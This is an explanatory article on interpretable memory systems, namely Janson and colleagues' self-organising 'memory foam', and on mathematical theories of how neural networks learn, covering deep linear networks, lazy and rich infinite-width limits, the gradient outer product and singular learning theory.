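Setting k above zero makes every dent in U fade exponentially with age. With k = 0.1, a dent loses half its depth in about seven time units, and about 1% is left after 46. This fading is slower and far more predictable than the collisions that destroyed memories in the 81-neuron network, but the system still loses past knowledge unless stimuli keep renewing it.

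Forgetting makes V flatten towards zero even if the stimuli continue. U eventually stops deepening because it recovers as fast as the stimuli deepen it, but V is still U divided by an ever larger t. The hollows stay where they are in U, but the state moves into them more and more slowly. A designer could avoid this by letting the state follow the slope of U instead of V.

### Reading off a decision

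In the 2017 version, a stimulus dents the landscape and sets the state x to the stimulus's position, from which x rolls downhill. Janson and Marsden picture a drop of mercury that dents the foam where it lands and then slides to the bottom of the nearest hollow. The hollow where x stops is the system's decision about the stimulus.

Suppose the foam has received three stimuli, two at 0 and one at 3, with g(z) = exp(−z²) and no forgetting. It has a hollow of depth 0.67 near 0 and one of depth 0.33 near 3. The border between their basins is at about 1.65, a little beyond the midpoint, because the hollow near 0 is deeper. If we ignore the dent it makes, a new stimulus at 1.6 ends up near 0, although it is closer to 3.

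The system makes this decision because it has met 0 twice as often as 3. This explanation is faithful because V is an explicit sum over the examples. It also predicts that if we delete one of the two stimuli at 0 by subtracting its bump, the landscape becomes symmetrical and the border moves to 1.5, so 1.6 ends up near 3. Few trained networks let us trace a decision to particular examples this exactly, or remove one example's influence without retraining.

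People can check such a sum in any number of dimensions, but Janson and Marsden could not plot the landscape even in four. They drew each possible input as a four-cornered shape and used colour to show the landscape's depth there. When too many of these shapes overlapped, they found the hollows by releasing a particle and seeing where it stopped.

### A tune on a flute

For the main test, an amateur musician played "Mary Had a Little Lamb" six times on a flute. The tune has 32 beats and uses three notes, G, A and B. Janson and Marsden cut the recording into overlapping windows of 0.75 seconds, roughly the length of a note, and used a Fourier transform, which splits a sound into its frequencies, to find the strongest frequency in each. They fed these frequencies to a one-dimensional foam eight times a second, with a bump width of √5, or about 2.2 Hz. Nobody told the system how many notes there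 were. It formed three wells:

| Note | Standard frequency (Hz) | Bottom of the well (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| G | 392 | 388 |
| A | 440 | 434 |
| B | 493.88 | 490 |

All three wells are flat by between an eighth and a quarter of a semitone. The foam averages what it receives, so the most likely explanation is that the flute itself was slightly flat.

For the second test, Janson and Marsden used a foam with four dimensions and gave it four frequencies at a time, spaced 0.75 seconds apart. Each point in this space represents a phrase of four notes, so a hollow represents a common phrase. Particles released in the landscape came to rest at the most probable phrases, and the pair showed five of them. Representing a sequence as a single point is a standard technique called delay embedding. The method needs it because a state that always rolls downhill must come to rest, so it can't reproduce a phrase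 as a repeating cycle. In 2011 Janson and Marsden left fields with cycles and more complicated attractors to future work.

These tests show that the equation behaves as the mathematics predicts. They are weak evidence that the system can learn, because the Fourier transform had already reduced a flute recording to a sequence of single frequencies, and a histogram of those frequencies would also have had three peaks.

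The choice of input can matter even more when the data are complicated. Suppose the foam received the tank photographs from the old story, with one dimension for each pixel. Sunny photographs resemble each other in most pixels, whatever they show, so the foam would probably form one hollow for sunshine and another for cloud. Its owner could discover this by examining the hollows, which is an advantage over a black box. But the foam would still sort the tanks by weather until someone supplied a better description of the photographs.

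The 2026 work also covers colours. Loughborough University reports that the prototype "identified and stored colours from visual data such as cartoon images", but does not give the number of colours or an error rate. Cartoons suit the method because they tend to have a few flat colours, which form tight, separate clusters. The university also mentions safer healthcare tools and accountable automated decisions, but none of the reported tests involved a medical or administrative decision or compared the prototype with another system on the same task. It acknowledges that the prototype is "relatively simple" and needs scaling up.

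### What Janson and Kloeden proved

The 2017 paper assumed that the two equations are consistent, but a field that keeps changing might become infinite or develop a sharp edge at which the state has no unique path. Janson and Kloeden (2018), in *Asymptotic behaviour of dynamical systems with plastic self-organising vector fields*, resolved this question for a simplified version in which the stimulus reshapes the field but never resets the state. This makes it possible to calculate the field first and then calculate the state's path through it.

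The stimulus must vary continuously, and c must be smooth and must not make the field grow faster than exponentially. The field must also point inwards far from the origin, meaning that a(x, t)·x is at most −1 wherever the distance from the origin is at least some number R. If the initial field is smooth and meets this condition, and c never weakens the inward push, the field can evolve in only one way and stays smooth. The state then follows exactly one path from each starting point and never escapes to infinity.

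Because the vector field changes over time, describing the system's long-term behaviour takes two concepts instead of the usual single attractor. The pullback attractor is the set of states the system can be in now if it started arbitrarily long ago. The forward attracting set is the region the state approaches in the distant future. Janson and Kloeden prove in two further theorems that both exist, but caution that a pullback attractor reflects the system's history and need not attract anything in the future.

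The memory foam does not satisfy the inward condition, because its dents flatten out with distance and a·x approaches zero. Its slopes are smooth and bounded, so the state still has a unique path, but nothing pulls in a state that starts far from every dent. The pull can be very weak even at short distances. If every G on the flute had been exactly 388 Hz, the dent at 400 Hz would be only about 3 × 10⁻¹³ times as deep as at its centre, so a note there would hardly move, even though it is mathematically in the basin. Adding a shallow bowl beneath the foam would satisfy the condition, though Janson and Kloeden say the condition may be stronger than necessary.

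The theorems are useful groundwork for designing a more ambitious c. They do not predict how many memories will form or whether those memories will match what the system was shown, so the claim about false memories needs a separate argument.

### False memories and lost ones

Janson and Marsden argued in 2011 that spurious minima do not occur. An ideal landscape has a hollow at each of the most probable patterns and nowhere else. The negative of the probability density is such a landscape, and the foam converges to it, "albeit smoothed by the kernel with a finite width". In 2017 they repeated that there is "no room for spurious memories".

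The smoothing breaks the argument. Place three equal bumps exp(−|z|²/s²) at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the centre. At the centre the three slopes cancel, and whether the landscape curves up or down there depends only on the width s:

| s² | Hollows in the landscape |
|---|---|
| below 1 | three, one towards each corner |
| between 1 and about 1.09 | four, including one at the centre |
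| above about 1.09 | one, at the centre |

At s² = 1.06 there are four hollows, although the system was given only three patterns. The fourth hollow is at the centre, where there was no pattern, so it is a spurious memory by the definition used for Hopfield networks. The other three have moved inward and lie about 0.59 from the centre instead of 1. The ridge around the central hollow rises by only about 0.04% of the hollow's depth, so a little noise would push the state out of it. With wider bumps, the central hollow is the only one left, and it is a blended memory like those Essex and colleagues found in their network.

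Carreira-Perpiñán and Williams described a triangle of this kind in 2003 in *An Isotropic Gaussian Mixture Can Have More Modes than Components*. Equal bell-shaped bumps on a line cannot produce more hollows than bumps, so the test with single notes could not have revealed the problem. The test with phrases was unlikely to reveal it either, because any two different phrases were at least 46 Hz apart in one of their notes, about twenty times the width of a bump.

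Narrow bumps prevent this kind of false memory, but if they are too narrow, every stray stimulus gets its own hollow, and a squeak on the flute becomes a false memory alongside the memories of the notes. Statisticians face the same choice of width in kernel density estimation, where they call it the bandwidth problem. The best width depends on the data.

Memories can also disappear without any forgetting term. In the earlier example, with two stimuli at 0 and one at 3, suppose a fourth arrives at 1.6 and its dent is included this time. The new dent merges with the one at 3, and the slope towards 0 leaves the merged dent with no low point of its own. The whole landscape then has a single hollow, at about 0.08, and a state placed at 3 rolls all the way there. The stimulus at 3 still contributes to the sum, but the system can no longer recall it. Its attractor has collided with an unstable resting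 point, which is also how memories were erased in the 81-neuron network.

Repetition alone is much less likely to erase a memory. The hollow at 3 would disappear only if the system received 0 about 176 times as often as 3. The foam keeps old memories well as long as they lie far apart compared with the width of a bump and few stimuli fall between them. Loughborough's claims of no false memories and no lost knowledge were reasonable for the musical tests, but they don't hold for the memory foam in general. They might hold for the 2026 prototype if it uses a different rule, although its abilities and musical tests closely match those of the earlier system.

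### A hundred points per axis

A computer cannot store the height of a landscape at every point, so it needs a finite description. It could record the height at each point of a grid, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points along each axis, the grid has 100 points for the single notes, a million for colours described by their amounts of red, green and blue, and 10⁸ for the four-note phrases. For a state with 81 dimensions, such as a grey picture of 9 × 9 pixels, it has 10¹⁶² points, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. By comparison, 3,240 weights defined the landscape of the 81-neuron network.

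Alternatively, the computer can store the position of each stimulus and calculate the sum of the bumps when needed. For the flute recordings, this would mean storing roughly 1,150 stimuli, which is easy even in four dimensions. But memory and computing time grow with the number of stimuli the system has sensed. Merging similar stimuli would save space, but it would also make the record used to trace decisions less exact.

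In 2011, Janson and Marsden criticised an older design, the probabilistic neural network, for this kind of growth. It also estimates densities, but adds a new unit for each training pattern. They wrote that their system avoids this, "at least within the mathematical paradigm proposed". The qualification is important because a program that stores one bump per stimulus grows in much the same way. The 2017 paper's claim that memory capacity is "in principle unlimited" likewise applies to an ideal landscape that takes up no storage.

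The system can also need far more data as the number of dimensions grows. According to a standard result for smooth densities and independent samples, halving the mean squared error of a kernel density estimate takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension, 4 times as much in four, and 2.5 million times as much in 81. Real data often vary in far fewer ways than they have dimensions, which helps only if those few ways can be found. Modern networks learn them during training, but the memory foam has no mechanism for doing so.

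Hardware made from a material that deforms by itself as stimuli arrive might in theory avoid the storage problem. But actual foam has only a few dimensions, and in 2011 Janson and Marsden wrote that the physical principles for such a device were "not obvious at the moment". Loughborough still lists new types of hardware among its plans.

### Is control of a neural network impossible?

The case for building a new system from scratch depends partly on how serious the problems with neural networks are. Balanov, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, said in the announcement that their design makes it "impossible to fully control how they learn and store information".

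Janson and Marsden gave two reasons for a similar view in 2017. The first is that a network's fixed architecture restricts the shapes its vector field can take, however freely the weights change. This is correct, because 3,240 weights cannot produce every possible landscape in 81 dimensions. The second is that networks are strongly nonlinear, so it is "generally impossible to predict or to control" where the next attractor will appear when the weights change. They state this as a general fact without proving it. The later study of the 81-neuron network supports it with detailed observations, but only for one type of network trained with Hebb's rule. Whether it holds for other recurrent networks remains unverified.

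Even if the first reason is right, controlling a network's memories does not require control over its entire landscape. It is enough to put hollows in the right places and keep them out of the wrong ones, and some networks come as close to this as the foam does. The continuous Hopfield network behind the comparison with attention is one of them. If its stored patterns ξ_μ all have the same length, we can complete the square and rewrite its energy, up to a constant, as

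E(x) = −(1/β)·log Σ exp(−β|x − ξ_μ|²/2)

The sum is the same as the foam's sum of bumps, with β = 2/s². Taking the logarithm changes the depth of the hollows but not their positions or the downhill direction at any point. If both systems roll continuously downhill, they have the same attractors and basins, including the false hollow in the middle of the triangle. The network also avoids the foam's flat regions, where a state hardly moves, because its standard update jumps to a weighted average of the patterns. So designers of at least one kind of neural network have as much control over its memories as they would with the memory foam.

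The more important difference is whether a system keeps a separate term for each example or stores many examples in shared weights. The foam and this Hopfield network are readable because they keep separate terms. The classical Hopfield network and today's language models use shared weights, which keeps them small enough to run but means that changing one weight can affect many memories at once. Balanov also said that the team can now "clearly see why current neural networks struggle with explainability". Shared weights are a plausible part of the reason, but explaining most current networks also requires a theory of what gradient descent does to those weights.

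## How training shapes a network: theories that can be calculated

Each step of gradient descent is simple, but in a large network the slope for every weight depends on the current values of the others, so nobody can follow them all by hand. Theorists therefore look for versions of the problem they can solve. Some remove the nonlinear steps from the network, some let it become infinitely wide, and others seek laws that hold for averages over many weights.

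### A network with an exact solution

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no max(0, ·) step or similar rule between them. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix (a table of weights), so two layers compute y = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could produce the same outputs, so the second layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it does change how the network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out exactly how learning changes in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

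The task can be split into components, each linking one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the desired outputs. A component's strength, s, measures how strongly the training data link the two patterns. Suppose the inputs are living things and the outputs are their properties. The difference between animals and plants forms a strong component because it affects many properties of every item. The difference between a canary and a robin forms a weak one.

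For a single component, let a be the weight from the input pattern to the middle layer and b the weight from there to the output pattern. The network reproduces the component with strength u = ab, and the loss is ½(s − ab)². With very small steps, gradient descent becomes

τ·da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ·db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ sets the time scale. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so both grow slowly while they are small. If they start out equal they stay equal, and u follows

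τ·du/dt = 2u(s − u)

From a starting value u₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

Setting u to s/2 gives the time to half strength, (τ/2s)·ln(s/u₀ − 1). With u₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, a component of strength 4 gets there more than three times as fast as one of strength 1:

| Strength s | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
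| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

Between about 1.31 and 2.35, the network has nearly finished learning the strong component and has barely begun the weak one. The loss therefore drops, stays almost level for a while and drops again. A one-layer network would not learn in stages, because its equation would be τ·dw/dt = s − w. Starting from zero, every component would reach half its strength at t = 0.69, however strong it was.

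In the landscape picture, the point a = b = 0 is a saddle. Small starting weights put the network close to this saddle, and the plateau lasts until the network moves away. The full landscape has many saddles, but every local minimum is also a global one. If the middle layer has too few neurons for all the components, the network learns only the strongest ones.

The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that already line up with the components. In simulations, linear networks that started from small random weights still followed the curves closely. A network with S-shaped activation functions also followed them closely as it learned the properties of 32 items from a branching family tree, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this match probably depends on the task.

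Linearity is a more serious restriction. A linear network cannot solve even the two-switch task, because if each switch alone gives 1, both together must give 2. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach to networks with max(0, ·) units by calculating how linear modules inside them train. According to Simon and colleagues, nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, but nobody has a general solution for how they train.

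### Two kinds of infinitely wide network

Physicists often simplify a system by treating it as infinitely large. For example, they derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles, but it works well for the gas in a balloon. Similarly, a neural network can be treated as having infinitely many neurons per layer. This limit has two versions, which differ in how the network scales its output.

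Suppose a network adds up contributions from n neurons and divides the sum by √n, and training has to change the output by 1. Changing one neuron's weights by 1 changes the output by about 1/√n. Together, the neurons can produce the required change if each one's weights change by 1/√n, since n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. With a million neurons, each one's weights change by about 0.001, and it responds to almost the same inputs as before training. If the network divides the sum by n instead, each neuron's weights have to change by about 1, however many neurons there are. Theorists call training "lazy" when the weights hardly change and "rich" when they do.

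In the lazy limit, one fixed function of pairs of inputs describes the whole of training. It is the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists the slopes of the output for x with respect to every weight at the start of training. A gradient step that corrects the output for x′ also changes the output for x, in proportion to K(x, x′).

In the two-switch network, when only v is adjustable, the slope of the output is h₂, so K(x, x′) is h₂(x)·h₂(x′). For the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 0), h₂ is 1, so K is 1, and any correction at (2, 0) changes the answer for (1, 1) by the same amount. For (1, 0), h₂ is 0, so the answer doesn't change. One could therefore have predicted from K, before retraining, that learning the new example would make the network get the old one wrong.

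If training minimises the squared error and the output starts at zero, the finished network computes

f(x) = Σ cᵢ·K(x, xᵢ)

with one term for each training example xᵢ. A lazy network therefore resembles the memory foam, since each output is a sum over examples even though all the examples share the same weights. One difference is that the coefficients cᵢ depend on the whole training set, so removing one example also changes the terms for the others. Researchers have used this kernel to trace the outputs of real networks to their training data, and it also allows accurate predictions of a lazy network's average error on new data.

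Most networks, however, are not lazy. Simon and colleagues point out that the theory often overestimates how much data a network needs, because real networks adapt their internal features to the task and so need less data. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model, comes close to the lazy limit.

An experiment reproduced from earlier work shows how the weights differ between the rich and lazy regimes. A network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. With its output multiplied by 0.1 (the rich regime), the neurons' weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. With a multiplier of 30 (the lazy regime), the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Someone inspecting the rich network could identify the three directions, while the lazy network's neurons would look much as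 they did before training. A scaling choice that developers make before training can therefore affect how readable a network is.

### Training settings that carry over

Developers also have to choose settings such as the learning rate, the step size of gradient descent. A setting that suits a small model may be wrong for a large one, and searching for the right value on the large model takes a lot of computation.

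The theory of infinite width offers a way around this. In this theory, the learning rate is η₀·(width)ᶜ, and the goal is to find exponents, for this and other settings, that keep training from exploding or stalling as the width grows. All such choices lead to either lazy or rich training. The rules for rich training are known as the maximal update parameterization, or μP. A developer who follows them can tune η₀ on a small model and reuse it on a wide one.

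Simon and colleagues present results for transformers of several widths trained on a collection of Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as the models became wider under the usual rules, but stayed nearly constant under μP. This is probably the best practical result that the calculable theories have produced, because it lets developers use small models to choose the learning rate for a large one.

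The theory does not fully explain why the method works so well. It describes infinitely wide networks, but the width of real models is far smaller than the number of examples they learn from. For the method to work on real models, the best settings must stabilise quickly as width increases, and researchers have only begun to explain why they do. The method also gives control only over the training process. Getting the learning rate right at the first attempt does not reveal whether the network has learned to recognise tanks or clouds.

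### Which inputs matter

A formula called the average gradient outer product comes closer to that question. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed it as a general account of how networks choose features, and *Science* published a later version of the work in March 2024. The formula uses the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs:

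G = average over the training data of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

Here ∇f(x) is the list of slopes for one example, and ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ is the table of their pairwise products. The diagonal of G shows how strongly the output responds to each input on average, and the other entries show which responses tend to occur together.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues claim that training makes WᵀW, where W is the first layer's weights, proportional to the table G or to some power of G. Each diagonal entry of WᵀW is the sum of the squared weights attached to one input, so the claim roughly means that a network gives large weights to the inputs that most affect its answer. They make the same claim for every later layer, using the slopes with respect to that layer's own inputs.

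In the function f = x₁x₂, suppose x₁ and x₂ are two of ten independent inputs that follow the standard normal distribution. The slopes are x₂ for the first input, x₁ for the second and 0 for the other eight. The averages of x₁² and x₂² are both 1, and the average of x₁x₂ is 0. The first two diagonal entries of G are therefore 1 and all its other entries are 0, so G keeps exactly the two relevant inputs. Neither input on its own is correlated with the product, so correlation would miss both, and a deep linear network would have no component to learn.

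However, f = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 has slopes x₁ and x₂ and gives the same matrix. G shows which inputs a network uses but not what the network computes from them.

The match appears in several kinds of network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two matrices. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) reports high correlations in the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG and ResNets. The *Science* paper extended the claim to language models such as GPT-2.

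One experiment found a real case like the tank story. A network that detected lipstick in photographs of celebrities was 90.79% accurate, but G was largest around the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66%. It fell by 27.22% when they replaced the eye region marked by G. G correctly indicated which change would reduce accuracy more, so it passes a test of faithfulness under intervention.

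The formula also works outside neural networks. A kernel machine predicts by comparing each new input with the training examples, normally using a fixed measure of similarity. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained one, calculated G, used G to reweight the inputs, and repeated the process. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues later tested this method on 120 datasets in *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025), and it raised average accuracy from 83.71% to 85.10%. This supports G as a way to select features, but it does not show that networks select them the same way.

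### Where the match breaks down

*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that the similarity is typically high but below 1, and that it varies with the starting weights, the architecture, the data and the training procedure. Several groups have tried to explain the match. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, trace it to an alignment between weights and slopes that develops during training. They also designed a training rule that strengthens this alignment, and the rule improved the features networks learned.

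In the two-weight example from Saxe and colleagues, the slope of the output is ab, so G is (ab)². Because a equals b, the first layer's a² is exactly the square root of G. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that for deep linear networks with L layers the right power is 1/L, provided that neighbouring layers start out balanced, as a and b do. If they don't, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, brings them into balance over time.

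With nonlinear units, WᵀW can fail to match any power of G even when the network computes its target function exactly. Tansley and colleagues use the function max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), with inputs equally likely to be positive or negative. A network with two middle neurons can compute it in essentially one way, with one neuron for each input, so WᵀW has zeros off the diagonal. But both slopes equal 1 whenever both inputs are positive, which puts a positive number off the diagonal of G, and no power of G removes it. Adding a third neuron that receives both inputs but has no effect on the output makes the match exact.

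Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive an alternative that has to hold. When training with weight decay has converged, the slope of the total loss is zero for every weight. Multiplying this condition by the weights gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ)·Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ

where n is the number of examples, λ is the strength of the weight decay, hᵢ is the layer's input for example i, and gᵢ is the slope of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ. They show for some kernel machines that this formula and G have a similar structure, which helps to explain why G usually works.

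They also constructed a case where G fails badly. The target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 examples are the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point only the first two inputs affect the output, so they dominate G. The network still needs its largest weights for x₃ and x₄, because their term has a coefficient fifty times as large. The similarity between G and the weights was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the new formula. These data are artificial, but in general an average over typical inputs can miss what a network does on rare ones, which may matter most in a safety-critical system.

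In networks trained on small photographs, the new formula matched the weights poorly until near the end of training. It also holds wherever the slope is zero, including at bad solutions, so it cannot predict which solution training will reach.

### Laws without an explanation

The best-known regularity in deep learning is that, within a family of similar networks, the loss on new data falls as a power law in the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network. If the exponent for computation were 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in computation would multiply the loss by 0.79. Developers use these scaling laws to decide how to divide a budget between larger models and more data.

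Simon and colleagues compare these laws to Kepler's, which described the planets' orbits before anyone could explain them. Many researchers attribute the exponents to structure in the data, but no theory reliably predicts them for realistic networks.

The deep linear network suggests how a smooth law could arise from sudden steps. Suppose a task has components of strength 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The network learns a component of strength s in a time roughly proportional to 1/s, so by time t it has learned about the first t components. The squares of the remaining strengths add up to roughly 1/t, apart from a slowly changing logarithm, so the loss falls smoothly even though the network learns each component in an S-shaped jump. If the strengths were 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the exponent would be 1.5 instead of 1. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a reply to Simon and colleagues by a researcher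 in the field, argues that predicting real exponents would help test this picture. A correct prediction would have to account for the data, the architecture and the training algorithm together.

Another law is that gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size. In the two-switch network, the loss (2 + v)² has a curvature of 2, and each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.1, as in the earlier example, v converges to the minimum. With η = 1, v alternates between −1 and −3 forever, and with any larger η it moves farther from the minimum at each step.

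A typical network reaches this limit when it trains on all its data at once. The curvature in the steepest direction climbs to about 2/η and stays near that value. The network oscillates in the steepest directions without diverging, because the oscillations push it towards regions of lower curvature. The learning rate therefore affects both which solution the network finds and how fast it finds it.

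### A mechanics of learning

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that these results are the beginnings of one science, which they call learning mechanics. During training, gradients move a network through the space of possible weights, much as forces move objects in mechanics. The researchers want a theory that starts from the equations of training and predicts numerically how training proceeds, what internal representations the network forms and how well it finally performs.

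Simon and colleagues group the evidence into five bodies of work: exactly solvable cases, informative limits, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings, and behaviours that recur across very different networks. One such behaviour is that diffusion models with different architectures can produce nearly identical images from the same starting noise. The internal representations of language and vision models also seem to become more alike as the models improve, although they caution that this depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

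Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning. Mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the parts of a trained network that carry out particular computations, would be its biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals would be its psychology. The comparison suggests modest expectations for learning mechanics, because physics underlies biology but nobody can find out what a kidney does by solving the equations for its atoms. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They hope it can support interpretability by explaining when that field's assumptions hold, such as the assumption that features correspond to directions in activation space.

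They list ten open problems, including finding a solvable model that is nonlinear in both its weights and its inputs, defining a "feature" mathematically, predicting scaling exponents, and explaining why some optimizers (the rules that turn slopes into weight changes) work better than others. They expect a theory to solve these problems within a decade.

They also answer five objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that large, successful networks are recent, that the field has attracted many more researchers, and that other sciences also took decades. They concede that current theory covers objects far simpler than a language model, but argue that theories of small parts can already be useful, as with the transfer of training settings. They tell those who care only about a model's high-level behaviour that the different levels of study depend on each other.

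The objection that the real explanation lies in the data is harder to answer. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs theories of both data and learning, but most of the calculations depend on very simple data, such as uncorrelated inputs or random numbers. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* is sympathetic to the project, but its author has not found a satisfying theory of data. The closest candidate it offers is a model whose output depends only on the input's position along a single direction. The function x₁x₂ is slightly richer because it depends on two directions. Nobody knows how many directions, or what other structure, would be needed to describe photographs or text.

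The fifth objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues expect progress to come from human experts working with AI, but this forecast could be wrong. Their stronger argument is that people need a theory they can follow if they are to oversee AI systems, even if AI discovers it.

### From averages to single answers

These theories mostly explain how networks learn. The gradient matrix gives some information about memory, because it shows which inputs a layer's weights amplify most after training. The lazy limit explains single outputs as sums over training examples, but only by assuming that the network's internal features stay fixed during training.

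A scaling law could predict how the tank classifier's error rate would drop with more photographs of the same kind, but not that the classifier would fail on friendly tanks photographed on a cloudy day. The gradient matrix would probably show large weights on the sky. That is a real advance, but the matrix would not show how the network turned one particular sky into the answer "enemy".

The explanation of learning is also incomplete. Saxe and colleagues can calculate when each stage of learning will begin, but only in networks too simple to solve the two-switch task. Singular learning theory is an attempt to explain such stages in nonlinear networks from the geometry of the loss near its minima.

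## Why networks learn in stages: singular learning theory

The two-switch network can also give the right answers with other values of v besides −2. If we double all the weights going into the second middle unit and halve v to −1, the output stays the same for every input. Large networks have far more freedom to change their weights without changing their output. In singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, this freedom is central to how networks learn. Daniel Murfet, another mathematician, gave up a tenured post to apply the theory to AI safety at Timaeus, a research organisation. Its researchers have since joined a larger group called Resolution.

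### Counting the weights that matter

Classical statistics assumes that every setting of a model's parameters gives a different function, and that the loss around the best setting is shaped like a bowl. Under those assumptions, the number of parameters measures the model's complexity. Neural networks break both assumptions, which makes them "singular" models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) argues that the number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how much it has learned. Developers can often delete many weights, or train a smaller network to imitate the original, without losing much accuracy.

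The theory replaces the parameter count with the learning coefficient, λ. Choose a small tolerance ε and measure the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε to the power λ:

| Loss near the minimum | Volume shrinks like | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | ε | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | ε^(3/4) | 3/4 |
| (1 − ab)² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

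In the first row, the good settings fill a disc. In the last, only the product of a and b matters, so the good settings form a thin strip along the curve ab = 1. A direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance adds ½ to λ, one in which it rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and one that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that λ is therefore at most d/2 for a network with d weights, and often less. Lau and colleagues describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. A network with a low λ is simple in the sense that its weights don't have to be very precise.

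### Fit against complexity

Bayesian learning does not pick a single setting of the weights. It gives every setting a probability and updates the probabilities as examples arrive. After n examples, the probability of a setting is its starting probability multiplied by exp(−nL) and rescaled, where L is its average loss per example. (This requires a loss that measures how improbable the correct answers are under the model.) To compare two solutions, we add up the probability of all the settings around each. Watanabe's formula expresses the total as a free energy, F, and a lower F means a higher probability:

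F = nL + λ log n

Here L is the loss at the solution and log is the natural logarithm. The first term penalizes errors and the second penalizes complexity. The second term follows from the volume rule. After n examples, only settings within about 1/n of the minimum loss keep much of their probability. These settings fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ log n. The full formula has further terms, which matter less as n grows.

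Suppose a network has a simple solution with λ = 10 and a loss of 0.101, and a complex one with λ = 50 and a loss of 0.100:

| Examples | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,215 | 10,576 |
| 527,000 | 53,359 | 53,359 |
| 1,000,000 | 101,138 | 100,691 |

The complex solution always fits better, but its advantage of 0.001 per example outweighs its extra complexity only beyond about 530,000 examples. The switch is abrupt because the probability depends on exp(−F). At 517,000 examples the simple solution is about 10,000 times as probable as the complex one, and by 537,000 the odds have reversed. Both solutions exist throughout, whereas bifurcations created and destroyed the memories in the 81-neuron Hopfield network. A Bayesian learner can therefore jump to a more accurate and more complex solution as data accumulate, which looks like learning in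 stages.

### Measuring λ by disturbing the weights

Mathematicians know λ exactly for deep linear networks and a few other simple models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for a wider class of models. Researchers still have to estimate λ for transformers.

Lau and colleagues do this with a random walk that starts at the trained weights. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of data, adds noise, and pulls them back towards their trained values. The estimate of λ is the average rise in loss above its starting value during the walk, multiplied by n/log n. With 10,000 examples, the multiplier is about 1,086. In the bowl w₁² + w₂², an ideal walk would raise the loss by 0.00092 on average, which gives λ = 1. Where the loss depends only on the product ab, the rise would be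 half as large.

The method worked well on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where Lau and colleagues could check its estimates against the known values of λ. They also applied it to ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower estimates of λ and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. Nobody knows the true λ of this network, so the estimates are useful mainly for comparing runs.

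If the pull towards the trained weights is too weak, the walk drifts to a different solution, and if it is too strong, the estimate of λ mostly reflects the pull. The theory defines λ at a minimum of the loss, but researchers often want to measure it halfway through training. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) adds that the walk needs many passes through the data to settle.

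### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. They marked a boundary wherever the λ curve levelled off, and then looked for what the model had learned in between:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
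|---|---|
| 0–900 | which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads |
| after 17,000 | nothing significant that they could find |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If a text has mentioned "Natalia Janson" once, the head helps predict "Janson" the next time "Natalia" appears. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so it makes sense that previous-token heads form first. Training runs from other random starting weights had similar boundaries between stages.

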